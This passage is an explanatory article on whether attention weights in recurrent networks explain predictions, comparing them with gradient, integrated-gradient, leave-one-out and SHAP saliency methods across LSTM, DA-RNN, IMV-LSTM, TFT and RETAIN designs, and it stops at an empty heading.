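# Attention over inputs in recurrent networks as an explanation, compared with saliency methods

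## Recurrent networks, attention weights and saliency scores

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a text or the entries in a patient's medical record, one item at a time. It carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next as a summary of the items processed so far. Many recurrent networks also have an attention layer, which gives every step a weight between 0 and 1 and uses the weights to combine the hidden states into a single vector from which the network predicts. Developers often shade each input item by its weight and show the shaded text or timeline to users as the reason for the prediction.

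Saliency methods also give each input a score. They can be applied to any trained network, with or without an attention layer, to calculate how much each input affects one prediction. Attention weights and saliency scores often rank the same inputs differently. In 2019, researchers in natural language processing (the part of AI that deals with human language) began to dispute whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

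### How a recurrent network reads a sequence

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) opens with a film review whose writer wondered after fifteen minutes whether to walk out and ended by calling the film a waste of time. A network must classify the review as positive or negative. It first looks up a vector for each word, called the word's embedding, in a table learned during training.

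Recurrent networks can take in medical records in a similar way. *SurgeryLSTM* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 2,077 patients at the University of California, Irvine, to predict how many days a patient would stay in hospital after planned spine surgery. The input at each time step is a vector with entries for diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and personal details. Most entries are 1 or 0, indicating, for example, whether the patient has a particular diagnosis.

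Write xₜ for the input vector at step t and hₜ for the hidden state after that step. A recurrent network computes

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

with the same function f, and the same internal weights, at every step. The hidden state at "waste" therefore depends on the word "waste" and on everything before it. In the simplest design the network throws away all the hidden states except the last one and predicts from that.

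Plain recurrent networks learn long sequences badly because the error signal that training sends back through the steps tends to shrink towards zero or grow very large. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, proposed the LSTM as a remedy. It is built around a memory cell that can hold a value unchanged for as long as necessary. They explain that, with a memory cell alone, the same incoming connection has to store some inputs and keep others out, and the same outgoing connection has to release the stored value at some moments and hold it back at others, so training pulls each connection in two directions. The LSTM resolves this conflict with gates. Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step and multiplies by the values passing through.

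The 1997 design had an input gate and an output gate. A later revision of the design added a forget gate, which lets the cell clear itself. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found the forget gate to be among the most critical parts. In the common version, leaving out some optional connections, each gate has the form

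gate = σ(W xₜ + R hₜ₋₁ + b)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the input gate iₜ, the forget gate fₜ and the output gate oₜ each have their own W, R and b. A candidate value zₜ comes from the same kind of formula with tanh, which has a range from −1 to 1, in place of σ. The memory cell mₜ and the hidden state are then

mₜ = fₜ ⊙ mₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(mₜ)

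where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell passes its content along unchanged, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out. An LSTM could in this way keep a trace of "not" until "funny" arrives three words later.

The gates also make it harder to isolate the effect of a single word. Each gate's value depends on the current and earlier inputs, and the network multiplies it by other quantities that also depend on those inputs. The effect of "funny" on the output therefore depends on whether it follows "not" or "very".

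When an LSTM reads "waste of time" from left to right, its hidden state at "waste" cannot reflect the words "of time". A BiLSTM adds a second LSTM that runs from the end of the sequence to the beginning. At each position the network joins the forward and backward vectors into one, so every hidden state can reflect the whole sequence. This is useful for prediction but makes explanation harder, because the hidden state at a given word also carries information about the word's neighbours.

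### Additive attention

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the form of attention that most of these networks use. Earlier translation networks encoded a whole sentence as a single vector before producing the first word of the translation, and quality fell steeply as sentences grew longer. The new network kept the hidden states for all the source words and formed a new mixture of them for each word it produced. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

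In a classifier the layer works in four stages. It begins by giving each hidden state a score:

eₜ = vᵀ tanh(W hₜ + b)

In translation, the score also depends on what the network is about to write, and in question answering it depends on the question. This extra input is called the query. A film review has no query, and Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that classifiers either replace it with a learned constant or drop the term, as the formula above does.

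A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

For instance, scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 have exponentials of about 7, 2 and 1. These add up to 10, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

The third stage is the weighted sum of the hidden states, or context vector:

c = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

Finally, an output layer makes a prediction from the context vector c alone. For a yes-or-no question, the prediction is ŷ = σ(θ · c + b), where θ is a vector of output weights and b is a constant specific to this layer. Training adjusts v, W, θ and the rest of the network only to improve its predictions.

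Because the weights come from a softmax, they are never negative and always add up to 1. A word that supports a "positive" prediction can therefore have the same weight as a word that counts against it. The weights add up to 1 even in a review that expresses no opinion, and a step can lose weight only if others gain it. A weight of 0.7 describes one step relative to the others in the same sequence, so comparing it with a 0.7 in another review means little.

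Researchers have read attention weights as explanations since the method was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues displayed the weights as grids of grey squares, with English words along one side and French words along the other. Where the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the bright squares ran in reverse because French reverses the order of these words. A reader who knows both languages can check such a grid against which words actually correspond. Classification has no equivalent check, because nobody knows beforehand which words a network used to classify a review as negative.

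The same reading of the weights is still common. Oktarian, Luthfi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM*, trained a network of this type on 50,000 reviews of computer games. Their heatmaps show high weights on "stunning", "smooth" and "love" in a positive review and on "terrible", "crashes" and "boring" in a negative one, and they conclude that the heatmaps confirm the model's interpretability. *Time-Aware and Power-Law Retention Gating Mechanisms in LSTMs*, a survey of networks for irregularly timed measurements, makes a stronger claim about a design that multiplies each attention weight by a factor that shrinks with the time since the event. It says the products show "exactly which past events and time intervals drove each prediction", and it recommends the design for forecasting septic shock, where clinicians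 want a traceable reason for each prediction.

An attention layer can greatly improve accuracy without settling whether its weights explain the predictions, as in the hospital-stay network of Cho and colleagues. The network's predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in length of stay with the attention layer and 52% without it. Cho and colleagues also write that the weights let clinicians trace which events or features contributed most to each prediction. But the weights apply to time steps. They peaked near the date of surgery, which Cho and colleagues took as a match with clinical reasoning. The paper's ranking of individual predictors, with bone disorder and chronic kidney disease at the top, came from a different model, an ensemble of decision trees.

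### What saliency methods compute

A saliency method needs no special layer. It treats the trained network as a function f, where f(x) is the output for the class of interest, and measures how f(x) responds to each input. In the table, ∇ᵢf(x) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to the entries of the input vector xᵢ. The table also includes the attention weight for comparison.

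| Method | Score for input i | Can it be negative? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖ | No | One forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ | Yes | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + a(x − x′)) da | Yes | Typically 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| Leave-one-out, or occlusion | f(x) − f(x without input i) | Yes | One forward pass per input, plus one |
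| Attention weight | αᵢ | No | Nothing beyond the prediction itself |

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's vector. It discards direction, so like an attention weight, it does not distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Multiplying the gradient by the input restores the sign.

The gradient and gradient times input both depend on the slope at a single point, which can be misleading. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, and it would be 0 if x were 0, so the input made a difference. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and so is gradient times input. A network that is already confident in its answer can be in a similarly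 flat region.

Integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues' method, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input. The baseline, such as a vector of zeros for every word, stands for the absence of information. The method then multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline to the input. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 over a distance of 2, which gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the method divides the whole change in output among the inputs.

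Leave-one-out, the most direct of the four, measures how much the output changes when a word is removed or its vector is set to zero. A review with a word missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so some of the change may come from the unusual input rather than the loss of the word. Bastings and Filippova, who recommend saliency methods over attention, concede this weakness. Relevance propagation, another family of methods, passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs layer by layer.

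### Sensitivity and contribution

The scores in the table answer two different questions, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate them with an example about money. Suppose that a model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments as

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂

and that the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. This is sensitivity, and it is the figure to consult when deciding where the next dollar should go. The final capital is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 came from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. That is contribution, and it ranks the two the other way round.

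Sensitivity and contribution differ just as sharply in the hospital data. A network's output may be highly sensitive to the entry for chronic kidney disease in every patient. If a patient does not have the disease, the entry is 0, and gradient times input gives it a contribution of exactly 0. Whether that is the right answer depends on what one wants to know. A doctor might cite healthy kidneys as a reason to expect a short stay, but a method that uses zero as its baseline can never assign a contribution to the absence of a disease.

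The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to an input. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out are meant to measure the input's contribution to the output, and they give identical scores for a linear model such as the one about investments. Ancona and colleagues prove that full agreement requires a model that behaves linearly. An LSTM's gates generally make it nonlinear, so these three methods can also give different scores from one another.

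Saliency methods can disagree even on a function as simple as the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂). With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the entire path from the baseline. Leave-one-out gives 1 to each input, since zeroing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores add up to twice the output. A third approach, which SHAP approximates, adds the inputs one after another in every possible order and averages their effects, giving each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the first and third answers and admit that preferring one to the other seems "somewhat subjective". A finding that attention disagrees with "saliency" is therefore incomplete without the name of the saliency method.

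### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two largely unrelated senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. Scores over inputs are faithful if the high-scoring inputs are the ones the prediction depends on.

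Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, illustrate the difference between plausible and faithful explanations with a model that predicts rain. An explanation citing air pressure and cloud formation is plausible, while one citing an angry god of thunder is not. But if the model based its forecasts on the god of thunder, the second explanation would be the faithful one, and the model's designer would badly need to see it.

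Jacovi and Goldberg consider the reverse case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, which is the more dangerous of the two. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation looked sensible but left out the real basis of the prediction, the judge would trust the prediction more than was warranted. They also argue that people cannot verify that an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation, so human judgments of a heatmap measure its plausibility.

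By this standard, the heatmaps of Oktarian and colleagues are weak evidence. A heatmap that highlights "terrible" and "boring" looks right whether or not the network relied on those words, because a person would pick them too. There is also some reason for caution because only 49% of the reviews that the network labelled negative were in fact negative.

Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, warn that attention weights are not feature importance scores and that clinical papers on AI commonly confuse the two. But they make a similar mistake when they credit attention with genuine interpretability for physiological data. Their leading example is a model of anaesthetic depth whose weights on brain-wave frequencies agree with established neurophysiology. This agreement makes the weights plausible, but it doesn't show how the model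 reached its predictions, because the weights could agree just as well if the model had reached them in some other way.

Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. They cannot observe a network's reasoning directly and compare it with the explanation, so they rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. One common test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the results of such tests can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. They reasoned that any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails, and that it is more useful to ask how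 faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

### A prediction from three steps

Part of the path from input to output in an attention network is simple enough to calculate exactly. The output layer computes θ · c + b before it applies σ, and the context vector c is a weighted sum of hidden states. Multiplying out gives

output = b + Σₜ αₜ (θ · hₜ)

The push of step t, θ · hₜ, is how far its hidden state would move the output if the step had all the attention. The step's contribution is its attention weight times its push.

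Suppose that a sequence has three steps with the attention weights from the softmax example, and that b is 0.

| Step | Attention weight | Push on the output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The output is 0.37, which σ turns into a 59% probability of "positive". Step 2 contributes almost six times as much to the output as step 1, although a heatmap of the attention weights would highlight step 1. Setting step 2's hidden state to zero while keeping the weights fixed lowers the output to −0.03, which changes the prediction to negative. Doing the same to step 1 lowers the probability only to 57%. The heatmap also wouldn't show that step 3 counts against the prediction. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) makes the same point about Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, where a large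 weight on a very small vector adds little to the result.

These figures assume fixed attention weights. One could instead delete step 1 and let the softmax redistribute its weight. Steps 2 and 3 then have weights of 0.67 and 0.33, and the output rises from 0.37 to 1.00. Deleting step 2 in the same way changes the output by only 0.41. Step 1 therefore matters most on this test, because it had weight that would otherwise have gone mostly to step 2. This held the output down, which is not apparent from step 1's large attention weight or its small positive contribution. Jain and Wallace kept the weights fixed when they compared attention with gradients, so that comparison leaves out the effect of redistributing weight.

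So a single prediction can yield several rankings of the same three steps, and the user usually sees only one. The question is whether attention weights or saliency scores more accurately show which inputs a recurrent network's prediction depends on, and under what conditions. The example suggests that attention weights would match the contributions if every step had the same push, but nothing in the training described above makes the pushes equal. Even if they were equal, the weights would rank hidden states rather than words, and in a BiLSTM the hidden state at step 2 may depend heavily on the words at steps 1 and 3.

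## What an attention weight applies to: hidden states or input variables

An attention weight can measure an input's importance only if what it multiplies still represents that input, which is doubtful for the hidden states of a BiLSTM. To avoid this problem, some forecasting networks weight the input variables before an LSTM combines them, and others keep the variables separate inside the LSTM.

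### Mixing in the hidden states of a BiLSTM

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how far the hidden states mix their inputs. For each hidden state hₚ they took the length ℓ of the vector, calculated how sensitive ℓ was to each word's embedding, and turned the results into shares that add up to 1:

sᵢ = ‖∇ᵢℓ‖ / Σₖ ‖∇ₖℓ‖

They then calculated the normalised entropy of the shares, where n is the number of words:

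H = −(Σᵢ sᵢ log sᵢ) / log n

H is 0 if a single word has all the influence on the hidden state and 1 if every word has the same influence. In BiLSTMs with ordinary softmax attention, H averaged 0.71 on film reviews, 0.75 on newsgroup posts and 0.93 on single sentences about films. In a 20-word sentence, H would be 0.93 if about 16 words had equal influence and the other four had none.

These figures show a lot of mixing, but they do not show that a word has little influence on its own hidden state. If each word in a 200-word review had 40% of the influence on its own state and the other 199 words shared the rest equally, H would be 0.73, close to the figure for film reviews. Meister and colleagues tested attention as an explanation more directly by comparing the attention weights with gradient-based importance scores. The weights correlated notably more strongly with the scores for hidden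 states, which they multiply, than with the scores for the words at the same positions.

Sparse attention replaces the softmax with a function that can give many positions a weight of exactly zero. The words at those positions can still affect the prediction. For example, "not" could have a weight of zero and still change the prediction through the hidden state at "funny". The entropy of the hidden states hardly fell with sparse attention (0.72, 0.68 and 0.91 on the same three datasets). On the film reviews, sparser attention correlated less with the importance of the words. Meister and colleagues suggest that training with sparse attention may lead the model to spread information over more hidden states.

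When a network reads several variables at each time step, each hidden state combines all of them with information from other steps. Attention weights over time steps, like those in the hospital-stay network, therefore cannot rank the variables.

### Weighting the variables first: DA-RNN

*A Dual-Stage Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Time Series Prediction*, by Qin, Song and colleagues (2017), introduced DA-RNN, a network that weights each input variable before passing it to the LSTM. The network predicts the next value of one series from that series' past values and from other series. In one experiment, it predicted the Nasdaq 100 share index minute by minute from the share prices of 81 companies.

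At each time step t, the network gives series k a score and a weight, and multiplies the current value of the series by the weight:

eₜᵏ = vᵀ tanh(W [hₜ₋₁; mₜ₋₁] + U xᵏ)

(αₜ¹, …, αₜⁿ) = softmax(eₜ¹, …, eₜⁿ)

x̃ₜ = (αₜ¹ xₜ¹, …, αₜⁿ xₜⁿ)

Here xᵏ is the whole recent window of series k (ten minutes in the share experiment), and hₜ₋₁ and mₜ₋₁ are the LSTM's previous hidden state and memory cell. The LSTM then reads x̃ₜ instead of the original values. A second LSTM makes the prediction, using an ordinary attention layer with weights β over the first LSTM's hidden states.

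DA-RNN therefore has weights over both variables and time steps, but only the α weights apply to individual inputs. Each αₜᵏ multiplies the value of one variable at one time. The β weights apply to hidden states that already mix all the variables, so they have the same weakness as attention in a BiLSTM. The index's own past values go directly into the second LSTM without an α weight, although the recent past of a series is often the best guide to its next value.

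The score formula uses the same parameters v, W and U for every series, so two series with the same values over the window always get the same weight, even if the network relies heavily on one and ignores the other. Only the LSTM that reads the weighted values can treat the two series differently, and that difference does not show up in α.

Qin and colleagues tested the α weights by adding 81 noise series to the inputs, made by shuffling the original share prices. The network gave larger weights to the 81 real series than to the noise. They describe its accuracy as comparable to that without the noise, although the root-mean-square error rose from 0.33 to 0.42. The experiment is good evidence that the weights can separate real series from shuffled ones, but it does not test how they rank the real series, which is what a user of the explanation would usually want to know. The plots also show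 only one time step, though similar patterns appeared at others.

Input attention can also select whole input vectors from earlier steps, as in the LSTM cell from *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019).

### Separate hidden states: IMV-LSTM

Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, objected that attention in DA-RNN and similar networks relies on hidden states that encode all the variables, which biases the weights as measures of variable importance. The objection clearly applies to DA-RNN's β weights. It applies less directly to the α weights, which multiply single variables but are computed partly from a hidden state that encodes all of them.

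Their own network, IMV-LSTM, gives each variable its own block of hidden state. The candidate value for variable n depends only on the block and the current value of that variable:

zₜⁿ = tanh(Wⁿ hₜ₋₁ⁿ + Uⁿ xₜⁿ + bⁿ)

In the IMV-Tensor version, the gates follow the same rule, so the network amounts to a set of small LSTMs that run in parallel without exchanging information. In the IMV-Full version, each gate depends on all the variables, so one variable can affect another's block. For example, if a gate on the wind speed block closes whenever it rains, rainfall affects that block. The variables are therefore completely separate only in IMV-Tensor, although Guo and colleagues argue that the gates in IMV-Full keep the variables organised because they only scale each block.

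Attention then works in two stages. The network first combines the hidden states of each variable over time, with weights αₜⁿ that add up to 1 for that variable:

gⁿ = Σₜ αₜⁿ hₜⁿ

From gⁿ and the variable's last hidden state, it makes a separate forecast μₙ for each variable. A softmax over the variables supplies weights πₙ, and the final forecast is

ŷ = Σₙ πₙ μₙ

In IMV-Tensor, μₙ depends only on the history of variable n, so πₙ weights a quantity that represents a single variable. A large weight still need not indicate a large influence. Suppose the network forecasts room temperature, and a variable with a constant weight of 0.8 always produces a forecast of 20 degrees. It contributes 16 degrees to every prediction, but the difference between predictions for a warm day and a cold one comes entirely from the variables that share the other 0.2.

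Guo and colleagues found the raw weights hard to interpret. On data from an Italian solar power plant, the weights of three variables varied so much between examples that their histograms did not clearly separate important variables from unimportant ones. The ranking they publish therefore uses a different quantity. For each training example they calculate

qₙ ∝ πₙ · p(y | variable n)

where the last factor is the probability that the forecast from variable n gave to the actual outcome y. The average of qₙ over the training data is the variable's importance. A variable thus gains importance if its own forecasts turn out to be accurate. This may be useful for learning about the data, but it is not an explanation of a single prediction, since nobody knows y when the network makes one.

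For air pollution in Beijing, the network ranked wind speed, pressure, snow and rain highly, which is plausible because it agrees with earlier research on the city's air. Guo and colleagues also tested the rankings by retraining each network on only the half of the variables it had ranked highest and comparing the errors. They also tried choosing the variables by their simple correlation with the target.

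| Network and how it ranked the variables | Beijing air pollution | Solar power output | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMV-Tensor, by its own importance values | 24.29 → 24.12 | 156.32 → 157.64 | 0.009 → 0.007 |
| IMV-Tensor, by correlation with the target | 24.29 → 24.84 | 156.32 → 161.98 | 0.009 → 0.013 |
| DA-RNN, by its attention weights | 25.31 → 25.09 | 163.29 → 171.30 | 0.019 → 0.026 |
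| RETAIN, by its contribution scores | 31.12 → 49.25 | 250.69 → 226.38 | 0.048 → 0.060 |

*Root-mean-square error with all variables → with the top half. Lower is better.*

IMV-Tensor forecast almost as accurately with half its variables, and it did better with the variables it ranked highest than with those chosen by correlation. DA-RNN and RETAIN, a network for medical records, each got worse on two of the three datasets. The experiment shows that IMV-Tensor's highest-ranked variables contain enough information for a good forecast, but not that the original network relied on them, because the retrained network may use different variables. Guo and colleagues note that dew point and pressure are correlated in the Beijing data and that pressure alone is enough. A network that had relied on dew point could still forecast well after being retrained without it.

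IMV-LSTM is still in use. *Comparison of Deep Learning Models for LAI Simulation and Interpretable Hydrothermal Coupling* (2025) uses IMV-Tensor to model leaf growth on China's Loess Plateau, and says the model is interpretable partly because it represents each variable separately.

### Variable selection in the Temporal Fusion Transformer

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), which returns to weighting variables before an LSTM processes them. A Transformer-style attention layer over time steps follows the LSTM. The TFT forecasts several future steps at once from three kinds of input: fixed facts such as a shop's location, past measurements, and information known in advance such as public holidays.

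The network first turns each variable j at time t into a vector uₜʲ. It then calculates the weights, processes each vector separately, and adds up the results:

αₜ = softmax(G(uₜ¹, …, uₜⁿ, c))

ũₜʲ = Gⱼ(uₜʲ)

rₜ = Σⱼ αₜʲ ũₜʲ

Here c is a summary of the fixed facts. G and Gⱼ are small networks that add a gated correction to their input and then normalise the result. The LSTM takes rₜ as input. When ũₜʲ is weighted, it depends only on variable j at time t, so the weight applies to a single input. Unlike the shared formula in DA-RNN, G has separate parameters for each variable and can learn to give one variable consistently more weight.

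The weights add up to 1 within each of the three kinds of input (fixed, past and future), which makes them easy to misread. In Lim and colleagues' experiment on electricity use, the hour of day had a median weight of 0.462 among the past inputs and 0.738 among the future ones, and the network provides no rule for combining the two. The customer's identity number had a weight of 1.000 because it was the only fixed input, and it would have had the same weight even if it had been useless.

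As evidence that the weights are meaningful, Lim and colleagues give tables of their typical values over the test data. For grocery sales in Ecuador, past sales had the highest median weight among the past inputs, at 0.324, and national holidays had the highest among the future inputs, at 0.220. They consider the selected inputs intuitively important. They also replaced the weights with coefficients that were the same for every example, which raised one measure of forecasting error by 4.1% on average. This shows that adapting the weights to each example improves the forecasts, but not that the forecasts depend on the variables with the largest weights.

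More recent papers often interpret the weights in the same way. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) studies river flow and finds that rain and snowfall have the largest weights among the inputs that change over time, followed by solar radiation. It treats the weights as relative importance and supports them with the known role of such variables in the water balance. *Accelerated surrogate dynamics for dynamical, stochastic system evolution* (2026) likewise presents variable selection as a way to gain insight into which variables are important in an otherwise complex model.

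### Small values, rescaling and correlated variables

Weighting a variable directly avoids the problem of mixed hidden states, but the weight is still only one factor in the variable's effect. In DA-RNN, a weight of 0.5 on a value of 0.02 passes on 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 3 passes on 0.3. Small values are common because developers often rescale each variable so that its average is zero. A temperature near the average then passes on almost nothing, however large its weight. The TFT is less exposed to this problem because each Gⱼ ends by normalising its vector, so a temperature near the average can still produce a vector of normal size. But that vector may be much the same at every temperature, and then even a large weight passes on little information about the temperature.

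Later layers can also undo a weight. For example, a network could give two variables constant weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and its LSTM could then multiply the weighted values by 1 and 9, so that both variables enter the calculation with a factor of 0.9. An otherwise identical network could use weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and multiply both weighted values by 1.8. The two networks make the same prediction for every input, but judging by the weights, one variable would seem much more important than the other in the first network and equally important in the second.

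Saliency methods do not have this weakness. Gradients, integrated gradients and leave-one-out depend only on how the output responds to the inputs, so they give the same scores for both networks.

The LSTM's multipliers stay fixed after training, so they cannot cancel a change in a variable's attention weight from one example to the next, such as a doubling between Monday and Tuesday. A change in a variable's weight may therefore be more informative than its average level, though Lim and colleagues report typical levels in their importance tables. Normalisation in the TFT does not rule out this rescaling, because standard layer normalisation includes learned multipliers, and each Gⱼ has its own.

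Attention weights are also hard to interpret when input variables are correlated. If two thermometers in the same room always show the same temperature, and an LSTM multiplies both weighted readings by the same number, only the sum of the two weights affects the prediction. Weights of 0.5 and 0.1 then give the same forecast as 0.3 and 0.3. DA-RNN's formula gives identical series identical weights, so the thermometers would split the weight evenly, and each would look less important than a single one would have.

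Real variables are seldom exact copies of each other, but many overlap. When Lim and colleagues forecast the volatility of share indices, the weight on the month as a future input ranged from 0.008 at the 10th percentile of the test data to 0.713 at the 90th, and the weight on the day of the month ranged from 0.069 to 0.913. They suggest that the day of the month may matter because markets behave differently around the turn of the month. However, the network also had the week of the year, which almost determines the month, and a count of days since the start of the data. Some of the variation could come from weight shifting between inputs that carry the same information, but this can't be determined from the weights alone.

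*OmniTFT* (2025), a version of the TFT for forecasting vital signs and laboratory results in intensive care, addresses this problem by adding up the selection weights within three broad groups of variables. According to the paper, many closely correlated measurements can spread the selection weight thinly and disrupt the later attention layer. A group's total stays the same when weight shifts between two of its variables, but it doesn't rank the variables within the group.

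### Tests with known answers

Synthetic data allow a more demanding test, because the experimenter knows which variables determine the outcome. Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, designed synthetic datasets for attention-based forecasters. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, tested the TFT's variable weights on synthetic data.

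Hertel and colleagues generated 120,000 two-week examples of hourly electricity demand. Demand followed a daily curve, adjusted for weekends, holidays, the month and a further variable that multiplied the load. Two more inputs were pure noise. The networks received the first week of demand and forecast the second. The researchers obtained the correct importance of each input by applying SHAP to the formula that had generated the data.

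The TFT forecast well, with an error of 0.059, the same as an ordinary Transformer's. But neither its past weights nor its future weights resembled the correct importance values, and no linear combination of the two did either. The noise inputs also had weights above zero, though this is a weak objection by itself, since a softmax never produces an exact zero. The mismatch for the other inputs is more serious, because a user who took the weights as importance scores would have misjudged what drives demand.

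The attention weights might still have described the network correctly. Hertel and colleagues point out that a model can learn patterns other than those that generated the data. For example, a network could forecast equally well by inferring the hour of day from past demand, and accurate weights would then show little reliance on the hour input. The test also favors SHAP over attention, because SHAP defines the correct answer. Even so, two SHAP procedures applied to the ordinary Transformer deviated from that answer on past demand, the hour of day and the day of the week. One of them replaces inputs independently, which can create impossible sequences such as Monday midnight followed by Friday noon. The paper's own network, SHAPformer, came closest, underestimating only the month. It trains with randomly hidden inputs so that it can make sensible predictions when some are missing.

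Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, tested whether attention weights on variables match the network's behaviour. Their network, which isn't recurrent, applies attention directly to the latest value and recent trend of each variable in irregular records, such as those from intensive care. On records with 37 variables, masking the three variables with the highest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while masking the three with the lowest changed it by about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

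The result is strong evidence that the highest and lowest weights differ in their effect on accuracy, but the network's formulas limit what the weights can explain. The network adds each variable's last measured value to its forecast without passing it through attention, so the weights apply only to the predicted change from that value. They also depend on which variables the hospital measured and how long ago, not on the measured values. Two patients tested for the same variables at the same times would have identical weights even if one had a normal potassium level and the other a dangerous one.

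## RETAIN: a model built so that each input's contribution can be computed

An attention weight on an input leaves out the input's value and everything that later layers do with it. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) presents a network for medical records, designed to combine the accuracy of a recurrent network with the readability of logistic regression, which gives every input a fixed coefficient. The network's later calculations are simple enough that its output divides exactly into one term for each medical code in each visit. Each term includes the attention weights, the input value and the output layer. The division is exact only while the attention weights stay fixed, which is the method's main weakness.

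### Linear embeddings and backward networks

In an ordinary attention network, a recurrent network produces the hidden states and a small feed-forward network produces their weights. RETAIN instead embeds each visit independently of the others and uses recurrent networks only to produce weights.

Suppose that a patient has made n visits. The vector xⱼ for visit j has an entry for every diagnosis, medication and procedure code, which is 1 if the visit's record includes the code and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies this vector by a learned matrix E:

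vⱼ = E xⱼ

The embedding vⱼ is therefore just the sum of the columns of E that belong to the visit's codes. Two recurrent networks then read the embeddings backwards, from the latest visit to the earliest. One has hidden states gⱼ and produces a single weight for each visit. The other has hidden states hⱼ and produces a vector of weights for each visit, with one entry for every coordinate of the embedding:

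(α₁, …, αₙ) = softmax(w · g₁ + a, …, w · gₙ + a)

βⱼ = tanh(V hⱼ + d)

The coordinate weights in βⱼ lie between −1 and 1, so unlike the visit weights they can reverse the sign of a coordinate as well as shrink it. The network multiplies the embeddings by both kinds of weight, adds them up and applies an ordinary output layer:

c = Σⱼ αⱼ (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ)

output = θ · c + b

For a single disease, σ turns the output into a probability.

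Choi and colleagues call β "variable-level" attention, but the entries of βⱼ weight coordinates of the embedding, not individual medical codes. Their heart-failure network had 128 coordinates and 615 groups of codes, and all the codes in a visit shared the same βⱼ. The coordinate weights therefore can't rank those codes unless they are combined with E and θ. The term "variable-level" is easy to misunderstand, and *RePrompT* (2026), which uses RETAIN to encode patient records for a language model, describes this attention as highlighting the contribution of individual medical codes.

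The backward reading order imitates doctors, who tend to start from a patient's most recent visit. Choi and colleagues also give a technical reason. RETAIN can make a new prediction after every visit. If it read forwards, its hidden state at visit 1 would stay the same however many visits followed, and so would the vector β₁ and the score used to compute α₁. With backward reading, a new diagnosis of heart valve disease can change the weights on an irregular heartbeat recorded a year earlier.

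### The contribution formula

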